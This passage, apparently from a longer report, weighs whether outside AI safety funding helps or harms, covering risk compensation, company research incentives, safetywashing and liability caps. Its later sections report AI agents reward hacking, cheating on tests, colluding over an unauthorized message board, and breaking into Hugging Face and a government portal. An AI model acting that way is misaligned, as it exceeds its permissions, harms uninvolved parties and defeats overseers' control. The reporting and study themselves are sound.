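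But some companies do wait, as Anthropic did with the first Claude and later with a model that was good at hacking. Current behavior may also be a poor guide to the future, since a company that releases a rude chatbot might be more careful with a system that could kill people.

Even a weak barrier could make a fix harmful if the hidden faults are bad enough. Let *p* be the chance that a visible fault is what keeps a system off the market. Let *a* be the harm this fault would do each month in a released system, and *c* the monthly harm from hidden faults. Now suppose a grant produces the fix *m* months early. If the company was waiting for it, people are exposed to the hidden faults *m* months sooner, at a cost of *cm*. If the company had released the system anyway, the fix prevents harm of *am*. Leaving aside the good the system does for its users, the expected value of the grant is

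*m*[(1 − *p*)*a* − *pc*]

When *p* is 0.1, the grant does more harm than good only if the hidden faults are more than nine times as harmful as the visible one. This condition is hard to meet if the visible fault helps people make weapons, but easy to meet if the visible fault is rudeness and the hidden faults could lead to human extinction.

Economists use the term risk compensation for people taking more risks because something protects them, as when drivers with seat belts drive faster. *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to AI but warns that a model with only this effect isn't realistic for any field. The formula above omits at least two other effects. Releasing a system gives many more people a chance to discover its hidden faults, and a disaster could begin even before release, while the company is training or testing the system.

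The formula also assumes that the fix does nothing about the hidden faults. If it removes a share *s* of their harm, the value becomes

*m*[(1 − *p*)*a* + (*s* − *p*)*c*]

The grant is then worthwhile whenever *s* is at least *p*, however harmful the hidden faults are. If *p* is 0.1, the fix only needs to remove a tenth of the hidden harm.

Researchers disagree about *s*. Christiano defends RLHF on the grounds that basic problems have to come first, which implies that *s* is positive in the long run. A commenter on Dai's essay thought that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. A model that gets high ratings for seeming honest may learn to hide the faults that raters would punish, in which case *s* is negative.

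*When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that whether safety research helps depends largely on whether safety failures come in degrees. If they do, a partial fix still reduces the damage, and more research is better. If a system is either safe or catastrophic, a partial fix may only persuade people to release a system they wrongly believe is safe.

Researchers could measure both *p* and *s*. To estimate *p*, they could look at cases in which a company reached its planned release date knowing of a serious fault. Dai is right about the barrier if companies usually postpone the release until they have a fix, while his critics are right if companies usually release on schedule and promise an update. A single postponement proves little, because a company may blame safety for a delay that had other causes. To estimate *s*, testers could keep some of the faults they find secret from the developers,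 then check whether those faults become rarer as the developers fix the ones they know about.

Outsiders rarely get the information they would need to estimate *p*. Critch and Christiano eventually stopped arguing about how alignment research affects release dates. One reason Critch gave was that nondisclosure agreements cover much of what people know about companies' plans and standards.

### Less time for treaties

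Alignment progress may also leave countries too little time to agree on treaties about powerful AI, as Critch warned. Suppose a treaty takes eight years to negotiate and a system is nine years from release. If alignment research shortens the nine years to seven, the treaty will come a year after the system instead of a year before.

Critch's threshold for release is the level of reliability at which a system benefits its owners, but a world full of such systems may need a much higher standard to stay safe. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger called the gap between these standards a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to use a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better one does many useful things, so companies have a huge incentive to deploy it even though it still isn't trustworthy. Krueger imagined making a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million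 chance of killing everybody. In a world of eight billion people, that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but the developer's personal risk is tiny.

Alignment research could also shorten the time a treaty takes. Christiano suggested that well-aligned AI might help countries negotiate and draft agreements. Another reply drew on Critch's own point about regulation, that companies find it harder to resist a demand once the methods to meet it exist. It argued that better alignment methods would therefore make it easier to outlaw products that do things nobody wants. In the example of the eight-year treaty, research that brings the release forward by two years does no harm to the schedule if it also shortens the negotiations by two years.

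A technical success can weaken the political case for caution. Dai worried that campaigners who talk only about misaligned AI taking over would lose their argument if somebody announced a breakthrough in alignment, even though other dangers remained. However, an early release can help governments see what they have to regulate. Critch was happy with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4 because it helped the public come to grips with AI.

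### The risk-awareness loop

The September 2026 argument that companies would do most sellable safety work anyway has a second part, about how people respond to incidents. When AI systems visibly misbehave, companies, governments and the public become more worried and put more effort into safety, which makes incidents rarer. People then relax and effort falls, until incidents become more common and the worry returns. Similarly, if someone brings an electric heater into a room with a thermostat, the boiler runs less and the temperature stays about the same.

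If this is right, outside research can be wasted even when no company would have done it, because the research reduces incidents and so makes everyone else less inclined to spend money on safety.

How much outside funding is wasted depends on how companies respond to it. Suppose there would be 100 incidents a year without any safety work, and each $1 million of work prevents one. If companies spend $4 million for every incident that still happens, they will end up spending $80 million a year, with 20 incidents left. If a foundation then adds $20 million a year, incidents fall to 16 and companies cut their spending to $64 million. Total spending rises by only $4 million, so the displacement rate is 0.8. But if companies instead spend whatever it takes to keep incidents down to 20, they will cut their budget by the full $20 million, and total spending will stay the same.

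Only visible faults affect the loop. Effort settles at a level that looks adequate, which may be far too low if a model has learned to seem better behaved than it is. Research on hidden faults doesn't reduce the number of incidents people see, so it gives them no reason to cut back on effort. The same is true of research on how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty.

According to the September argument, more incidents would even be welcome, as long as AI systems cannot yet take over. Later, too little safety effort might lead to a takeover instead of a warning. A foundation that prevents small incidents now could therefore prevent the scare that would have produced a treaty. The argument is that this would be only slightly harmful, because small incidents also prompt work that prevents bigger ones.

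But small incidents hurt people. A patient whose medical records leak didn't agree to serve as a warning to governments, and is certain to be harmed even if the treaty never happens. Governments may also ignore the warning, as the Pentagon apparently did with Grok, or draw the wrong lesson from it, for example by investing in AI systems as weapons after seeing one break into computers. The September argument already covers some of this. In it, the response to incidents is delayed and jerky, and the recommendation is to pay for political advocacy so that somebody is ready to explain the next incident to politicians.

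The evidence that incidents raise concern is better than the evidence that quiet periods reduce effort. Companies did become more interested in safety after the Hugging Face hack, but the argument includes no example of an AI company cutting its safety work because incidents had become rare. A researcher could look for one by comparing a type of fault that outsiders had made much less common with a similar fault that they had left alone. If the loop works as described, companies and regulators should soon put less effort into the first fault than into the second, and move the freed resources to something other than safety. If they move them to the next safety problem instead, the foundation's money has still increased the total amount of useful work.

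### Research without regulation

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) argues that safety research is dangerous because companies can ignore it unless a law requires them to use it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) When researchers show that models need another safeguard, cautious companies adopt it and slow down, while reckless ones carry on. The reckless companies' lead then grows, because better models attract more investment and help build their successors. The leading company ends up more reckless than it would have been if nobody had done the research.

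The essay describes the claim that caution slows a company down as perhaps the weakest part of its argument. It supports the claim with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cost the company business with federal contractors. But caution can win customers, as it did for Anthropic with Salesforce, and reckless companies adopt methods such as RLHF that improve their products. The argument therefore applies mainly to safeguards that cost more than they earn.

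The essay's argument also conflicts with Dai's. Dai fears that research will help companies release systems sooner, whereas the essay's concern is that it will make careful companies release them later. The two arguments differ most on research that exposes a fault without fixing it. Dai considers this the most valuable kind, because leaders who understand the fault will wait. The essay implies that only cautious leaders will wait, which could make things worse. A law that applied to every company would remove the conflict, since exposing a fault would then delay reckless companies too.

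The essay recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, ideally without spending less on research. *The current bottleneck is political will* has similar priorities, and its writer admits he has a stake because he heads a think tank that does this kind of work. He still wants research to continue because it is how people keep discovering dangers nobody had thought of.

Some people who work on AI safety accept that they may be doing harm. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who suspects the odds of his actions doing more good than harm are worse than 51 to 49. Karnofsky still thinks AI safety is a great cause to work on. Work with nearly even odds can still have a high expected value if the possible benefits are much larger than the possible harms.

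Moving the foundation's $10 million from research to lobbying would not remove this uncertainty. Even according to the September argument, technology companies would probably respond by lobbying more, although they would likely have to spend much more than the campaigners because the public distrusts them. The head of the think tank also admits he could be wrong about whether some kinds of AI regulation do more good than harm.

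## What company safety teams work on

Counting AI companies' published papers is one way to find out what safety research they already do and which grants would duplicate it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They included papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there, and put each in the single category that suited it best.

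Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives for companies to do such research. A reputation for safety helps a company attract customers and staff. Regulation may require a company to explain a model's decisions or to show that the model has passed certain tests. And some safety research makes products more useful, as RLHF did. The table gives the number of papers in each area, what Delaney and colleagues thought the research would do for products, and how they expected companies' efforts to change.

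| Research area | Papers | Benefit to products | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: RLHF and ways to judge answers that people can't easily check | 31 (39%) | large | no big fall |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | indirect | no big fall |
| Robustness: good behavior on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | allows riskier uses | no big fall |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 (11%) | some useful insights | no big fall |
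| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing it | 3 (4%) | may be negative | some growth |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | large | some growth |
| Safety by design: alternatives to today's methods with stronger guarantees | 2 (3%) | unlikely soon | stays thin |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 (3%) | little | some growth |
| Model organisms: models deliberately given a fault for study | 1 (1%) | little | stays thin |
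| Multi-agent safety: preventing harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | grows as agents spread | stays thin |
| Control: limiting the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 | little | some growth |

Companies published most on the kind of research that had already made them money, and most of the areas with little to offer products are near the bottom of the table. Interpretability is an exception. It accounts for almost a quarter of the papers, although its benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may explain this better than incentives common to all companies. The companies published only three papers on honesty, even though a model that reliably gave its honest assessment would be very valuable in medicine or finance. Some of the methods were still too theoretical to attract a business, and a company that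 found a good one might keep it secret.

The largest category combines research with very different commercial prospects. A company can use an improvement to RLHF almost immediately, whereas debate between AI systems may need years of further work. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that pay off quickly. The 39 percent is therefore a poor guide to how well companies cover debate.

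Incentives can also discourage research. A company that studies how its models might become deceptive creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which could count against it in a negligence case. If interpretability improves, governments may demand explanations that companies would rather not provide. Companies have good reasons to develop safety evaluations, but they also benefit if the tests are easy to pass, so outside work on evaluations can be valuable even when companies do plenty of their own.

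### How the forecast turned out

The forecast for model organisms now looks too pessimistic. Delaney and colleagues counted one paper, in which Anthropic researchers trained models to be deceptive and found that they generally stayed deceptive after safety training. In March 2025 Anthropic described a model it had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three discovered it. That June, OpenAI reported that models trained to give wrong answers on a narrow subject, such as car maintenance, began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. In November 2025 Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage code for safety research.

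Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue this work against its incentives. OpenAI's study is harder to reconcile with their forecast. One explanation is that the incentives changed. Customers who hand programming work to an AI agent don't want it to cheat, so a company can now gain commercially from learning how cheating starts and spreads. But a few well-known studies don't show how much of company research this work now makes up.

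Delaney and colleagues' other predictions have been more accurate. They expected research on power-seeking to grow, and in 2025 Anthropic researchers published work on fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak information. They also thought companies would work on control if outsiders showed that it was promising. The only paper they knew of that used the term came from Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, outside the three companies. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior resembles control. If outside research encouraged such monitoring, it increased company effort instead of displacing it.

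The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety was partly a result of the search method. Google DeepMind had a team working on interactions between AI systems and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among them. The search missed some of this work because the titles lacked the search terms or the first author worked elsewhere.

Topics have also changed across the field. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), research on attacking, defending or restricting models grew from 18 percent of AI safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025, as chatbots spread. Interpretability and related work fell from 56 to 33 percent. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent, although Critch had expected it to become slightly less neglected by 2030. The field grew so much that a falling share does not necessarily mean fewer researchers, but most of the growth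 was in research that companies can use to protect their chatbots.

### Products in everyday use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) included research on AI products after their release, which Delaney and colleagues left out. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at six American universities or five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft). They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability with a keyword search followed by a check with an OpenAI model. For most of the analysis, they divided the credit for each paper according to where its authors worked, so if two of four authors were at OpenAI, the company got half a paper.

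They also searched titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "hallucinations" that are connected with eight high-stakes areas. Only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4 percent) matched, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6 percent). These are percentages of all generative AI papers, including those with no safety purpose, so they don't show how much of the safety research addressed high-stakes uses. About 16 percent of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability.

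Commercial incentives are easier to see in the individual areas than in the total. Universities published 2.3 times as many papers as companies overall, but about six times as many on medicine and on misinformation. On factual and coding errors, universities published 28 papers and companies published 24, so these errors made up about twice as large a share of companies' research as of universities'. A customer who pays for a programming assistant will notice bad code, but the people deceived by AI-generated misinformation are usually not the ones who bought the AI.

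Lack of profit cannot explain every gap. Both groups devoted less than half a percent of their papers to how AI influences people's behavior, and none of these papers covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. *Brainrot* (2026) found similar neglect at leading AI conferences, where only 10 of 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to mental health and thinking, such as addiction and loss of skills. University researchers have no chatbot sales to protect, but they rarely have access to companies' records of how people use the products.

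Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial pressure and to a concern with human extinction, which focuses attention on the model itself rather than on how people use it. If the second explanation is right, companies neglect some everyday harms partly because their researchers are trying to prevent disasters that customers aren't asking them to prevent.

The search was also crude. Only 18 percent of the papers it found on finance were about safety, and it would miss a study of false answers that used none of the search terms. The data even lacked the full InstructGPT paper, which is probably the best-known alignment research any company has published.

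Unpublished research is a larger problem for all these counts. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it wanted to keep results from competitors. A company may also withhold research on new defenses to avoid helping attackers, and on harm from its products to avoid lawsuits. Counts of published papers may therefore understate how much of the most profitable and most embarrassing research companies do.

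### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can publish many safety papers without making its models safer than they would have become anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *Safetywashing* by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities. They define safetywashing as passing research off as safety research when it does little specifically for safety. A company might do this to improve its image, and an academic to win a grant. They also complain that people tend to accept almost anything from a famous safety researcher as safety work.

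Their calculation had three steps.

1. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores. A model's value on it was its capabilities score.
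3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety test, with higher always meaning safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. Without ties, this is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks.

If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the top two, *S* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80 percent. Identical rankings give 100 percent and opposite rankings give −100 percent.

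| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Good answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Answers that users prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Avoiding American stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Avoiding unethical behavior in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
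| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety test with a similar figure may be measuring much the same thing. About half of the safety tests had high correlations. The first two rows of the table are the closest to instruction-following. Ren and colleagues argue that if a highly correlated test does measure something desirable, more capable models will probably have more of it, and that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve.

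Companies have usually given their more capable models better safety training too, so the correlation might come from the training. Ren and colleagues' results partly answer this objection, since the correlation between capability and MT-Bench was still 64.2 percent in models without chat training. But size alone doesn't produce a good assistant, since tuning made a small InstructGPT model more useful than the much larger GPT-3. The correlations describe what happens when companies both enlarge their models and pay for tuning. This is enough for a foundation deciding whether to leave the work to companies, but it doesn't show that progress would continue if everyone stopped doing the research.

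Average scores also miss rare failures. A more capable model may answer almost every request better and still do something disastrous in one case in a million. Ren and colleagues accept that such cases might persist and point out that current alignment benchmarks would not capture them.

Ren and colleagues' criticism of research on overseeing very capable AI is less convincing. Researchers in that area often use GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and scores on it correlate 77.7 percent with capability. But an oversight experiment can use the same model throughout and test whether a non-expert judge gets more questions right with a new method, so greater capability could not explain an improvement. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to drop such precautions once a test becomes popular, and that companies then report the raw scores as progress on safety.

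Newer studies support the main finding but complicate it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of them. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlations with capability were negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

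One example is BBQ, a test of bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

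Desai and colleagues also found that how a test is scored predicts its correlation with other tests better than its subject does. Some of the correlation between safety and capability scores may therefore arise because both kinds of test use multiple-choice questions.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models working as agents. More knowledgeable models tended to do better at simulated retail tasks, the kind of work a business might pay for, but were not consistently safer. Knowledge, measured with two standard tests, had a correlation of 0.60 with success at the 40 retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in Anthropic's fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues expanded the comparison to about 40 models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34.

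Some models look safe because they are incompetent. One benchmark asks agents to carry out harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score of the 18 models tested. On another benchmark, it recognized only 4 percent of harmless behavior as harmless, the worst result of the 18. A company that wants good publicity can choose to report the benchmark on which its model does well.

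Models from different companies also differed in safety when their knowledge scores were similar. The comparison cannot show why, and it included only a few models from each company, but it gives some reason to think that both a company's choices and its models' abilities affect safety.

### Profit and conviction

Some of those choices come from what safety staff believe. All three companies had given reducing large-scale AI risks as a reason for their founding, but Delaney and colleagues deliberately left such values out of their analysis. They were unsure how these values would affect the choice of research, and thought profit might matter more as the financial stakes grew.

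In a comment on *a rocket interpretability analogy*, Greenblatt guessed that the direct commercial case accounts for less than half of the company safety staff whose stated aim is to prevent an AI takeover or similar disaster. He based this on personal experience and on what these teams tend to work on, and did not give a calculation. The estimate excludes the many employees who work on more ordinary safety problems. Greenblatt was sympathetic to the view that companies do much of what they call safety work for commercial reasons, and that this work has a negligible effect on the risk of a takeover.

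He also described how commercial motives can influence people who joined a company to prevent disasters. A project may get more support if it helps a product, and researchers may persuade themselves that commercially useful work matters more for safety than it does. Some think their employer's success is good for the world, which makes any improvement to its products seem worthwhile.

The essay suggests that interpretability is popular because it can improve capabilities, just as military interest helped fund NASA's rockets. Greenblatt doubted that direct commercial value explains much of the funding. Another commenter thought interpretability had not yet led to any major capabilities advance that would not have happened without it. In his view, researchers like the field because it offers well-defined projects and quick results, while other alignment problems can be "utterly soul grinding".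 A third said interpretability attracts people because it teaches skills that lead to well-paid engineering jobs. Either the appeal of the work or the career benefits could explain many of the 19 papers, even if no company expected to sell the results.

A company can also benefit from safety research that never improves a product. A well-known safety team may help it recruit talented people and reassure regulators, and one commenter suggested that companies invest in safety partly to prepare for problems they expect later. Greenblatt's "less than half" refers only to direct commercial use, so the rest of the spending isn't necessarily altruistic.

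Even a team that cares only about preventing disasters has no reason to repeat a published result. But such a team will probably move to another safety problem, and if it does, the money that a grant frees does good instead of harm.

However, research that a company does out of conviction can end when its priorities change. OpenAI's Superalignment team used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons do in the much smaller GPT-2. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and it was unclear whether the company would continue this work. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, moved to Anthropic to continue using AI to help with safety research.

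## Rare disasters and harm to third parties

Even a company with no convictions about safety would pay to avoid a disaster that could bankrupt it. But the company can lose only what it has, and a disaster can do much more harm than that to everyone else. Companies may therefore settle for less reliability than society needs, even in instruction-following, where customers want the same thing as everyone else.

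### What a disaster costs the company

Suppose there is a chance *p* each year that an AI system misunderstands an instruction and causes a disaster. For example, a bank might tell an agent to clear a backlog of payments, and the agent might bring down a whole country's payment network. If the total loss is *L*, society's expected loss is *pL* a year.

The company that built the agent expects to lose less. It can't lose more than *A*, the value of everything it has, so the most it can pay is *L* or *A*, whichever is smaller. It may also escape liability, because the victims can't prove which system was at fault or because a court blames the bank. If *q* is the chance that a court holds the company liable, the company's expected loss is

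*pq* · min(*L*, *A*)

In an invented example, *p* is 0.001, *L* is $2 trillion, *A* is $200 billion and *q* is 0.5. Society's expected loss is 0.001 × $2 trillion, or $2 billion a year. The company's is 0.001 × 0.5 × $200 billion, or $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $1 billion a year, but the company's by only $50 million. If it cost the company $300 million a year, a company that cared only about profit would turn it down.

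The next table keeps the other figures the same and changes the size of the disaster.

| Total loss | Society's expected loss per year | Company's expected loss per year | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million | 50% |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | $100 million | 5% |
| $20 trillion | $20 billion | $100 million | 0.5% |

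A company can't lose more than it has, so it has no financial reason to reduce damage beyond that amount. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, research that cut the damage from $2 trillion to $1 trillion would save society an expected $1 billion a year, but a company with less than $1 trillion would save nothing.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made the same point when all three worked at OpenAI. They expected a company to give catastrophes too little weight if its ability to pay caps what a catastrophe can cost it. They also explained why *q* may be low for less dramatic harms. People who are not yet born cannot sue, and if many companies together reduced people's trust in what they read online, for example, a court could hardly say how much each had contributed.

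The formula leaves out customers, who can punish a company without going to court. But even if they would certainly abandon it after a disaster, making *q* effectively 1, the company's expected loss would rise only to $200 million a year, a tenth of society's.

People who run AI companies also care about things other than money, and a large enough disaster would hurt them and their families too. Askell and colleagues used the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case but did not find it plausible. They warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit could help make that true.

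### Racing to release

Competition can push spending on safety even lower. Suppose two equally matched companies are each about to release a new model. Three more months of testing would reduce a company's own expected losses by $100 million and society's by $2 billion. But if only one company waits, it loses $1 billion in sales to the other.

Each company is $900 million better off releasing at once, whatever its competitor does. If the competitor waits, the company that releases gains $1 billion in sales and takes on $100 million in added risk. If the competitor releases at once, the company avoids losing $1 billion in sales by doing the same, with the same added risk. So both release at once, and neither takes sales from the other. Each company is $100 million worse off than if both had waited, and society is $4 billion worse off.

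Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They argue that, in the worst case, companies cut safety until winning the race is barely worth it. They think drug companies avoid this because regulation, lawsuits and customers make selling unsafe drugs expensive. They also admit that being first may not be worth much in AI, since followers can learn from the leader's research. AI companies now copy one another within months, which supports that doubt, but a lead of a few months may still be worth billions of dollars.

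AI companies say they feel this pressure. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that none pass a limit without showing that its safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argued companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. These are serious omissions, because companies have little reason to hold back if they can't tell whether their competitors are doing the same.

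An agreement may also be illegal. *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind of conspiring to slow down AI. The plaintiffs say the slowdown deprived paying subscribers of better products. If they are right about the facts, the case shows that customers' interests can differ from everyone else's, since a subscriber gets all the benefit of a faster release and bears very little of the risk. But the plaintiffs' lead lawyer says it would be dangerous to leave safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies.

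Other people distrust the companies' motives too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg refused to join the effort, citing liability and competition. A leading company could gain from limits that stopped others from overtaking it. The proposals are therefore weak evidence that companies would put the public first, and better evidence that they find caution expensive.

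### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four kinds of misaligned behavior that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

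Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend. The models in the incident were trying to cheat on the test, and they had also cheated during training. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead and received a high reward, which made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. It also noted that developers often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, so it is hard to decide which ones to punish.

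OpenAI had a similar difficulty with persistence. It valued persistence because complex tasks take a long time, but found that persistence can amplify misalignment. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. The models rarely gave up on these tasks and instead tried increasingly improper methods. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer OpenAI let them work.

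Customers pay for that persistence. In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) considers it one reason OpenAI's models have been better than Claude for research, and finds Claude less dangerous partly because it is sometimes "a bit lazy". A customer who leaves an agent to work overnight wants it to keep trying, but an agent that tries too hard may harm a company the customer has never dealt with.

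Lambert also suspects that models are more likely to hack when they act on what they think a user wanted instead of what the user said. This complicates Herd's picture of the ideal assistant as a good employee. An employee who guesses what the boss wants is useful mainly because the boss can trust them to know what is out of bounds. Some of OpenAI's agents did recognize in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, but they carried on, while others refused to take part.

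The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers' data or the products they used, and OpenAI never intended to release the model chiefly responsible. Customers could not have noticed the fault or switched to another supplier because of it. The test also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI gives customers. When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

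OpenAI had deliberately left out some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, and it already monitored many of its internal training runs, so the Hugging Face breach doesn't show that it protected only paying customers. It was less careful about warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a team saw agents using the internet without permission in May, and in June staff investigating an alert decided that the test could continue. OpenAI discovered the problem on July 19, after an alert about its own systems. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* calls this a failure of security culture and doubts that OpenAI would have noticed as soon if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face.

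### Whether the market corrected itself

OpenAI made expensive changes afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which costs it roughly another $20 for every $100 of computing that a monitored model uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for this. If the system detects a serious violation, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

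Some of the money went directly to instruction-following. OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents, and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. It now grades how a model completed a task as well as whether it did.

Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A $10 million foundation grant falls within that range, so outside donors can add little to what a frightened company will spend on preventing embarrassing incidents.

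But the market may not have produced this response. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, and it had another reason for them, since its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. State prosecutors were also asking questions, and Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena. Not all competitors followed. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

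Lambert predicted in August that pressure to increase revenue would end OpenAI's caution. That has not happened so far, since OpenAI paused again in September when another agent escaped from its training environment. The second escape suggests that the first fixes were not enough. Outsiders have had limited ability to check the fixes. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing whether its safeguards and planned changes would work.

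The incident is weak evidence about disasters in any case, because OpenAI could easily afford the damage, so the cap on what a company can lose had no effect. A warning like this can make a company think a disaster is more likely, and the risk-awareness loop predicts that effort will then rise. But if the company in the earlier example raises its estimate of *p* from 0.001 to 0.01, its expected loss rises from $100 million to $1 billion a year, while society's rises from $2 billion to $20 billion. The company has reason to spend more, but it still bears only 5 percent of the risk.

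A company is also less likely to pay for harm that its victims don't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), accessed public and non-public files. The prime minister said he did not believe it had reached any personal information, but OpenAI took months to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*), and *q* was close to zero during that time.

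METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and study the training data.

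### Harm when every agent obeys

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent hesitated because it thought it lacked permission, then treated a message from another agent as authorization. Businesses will want to prevent this, because a stranger's agent might otherwise persuade theirs to give away money or secrets.

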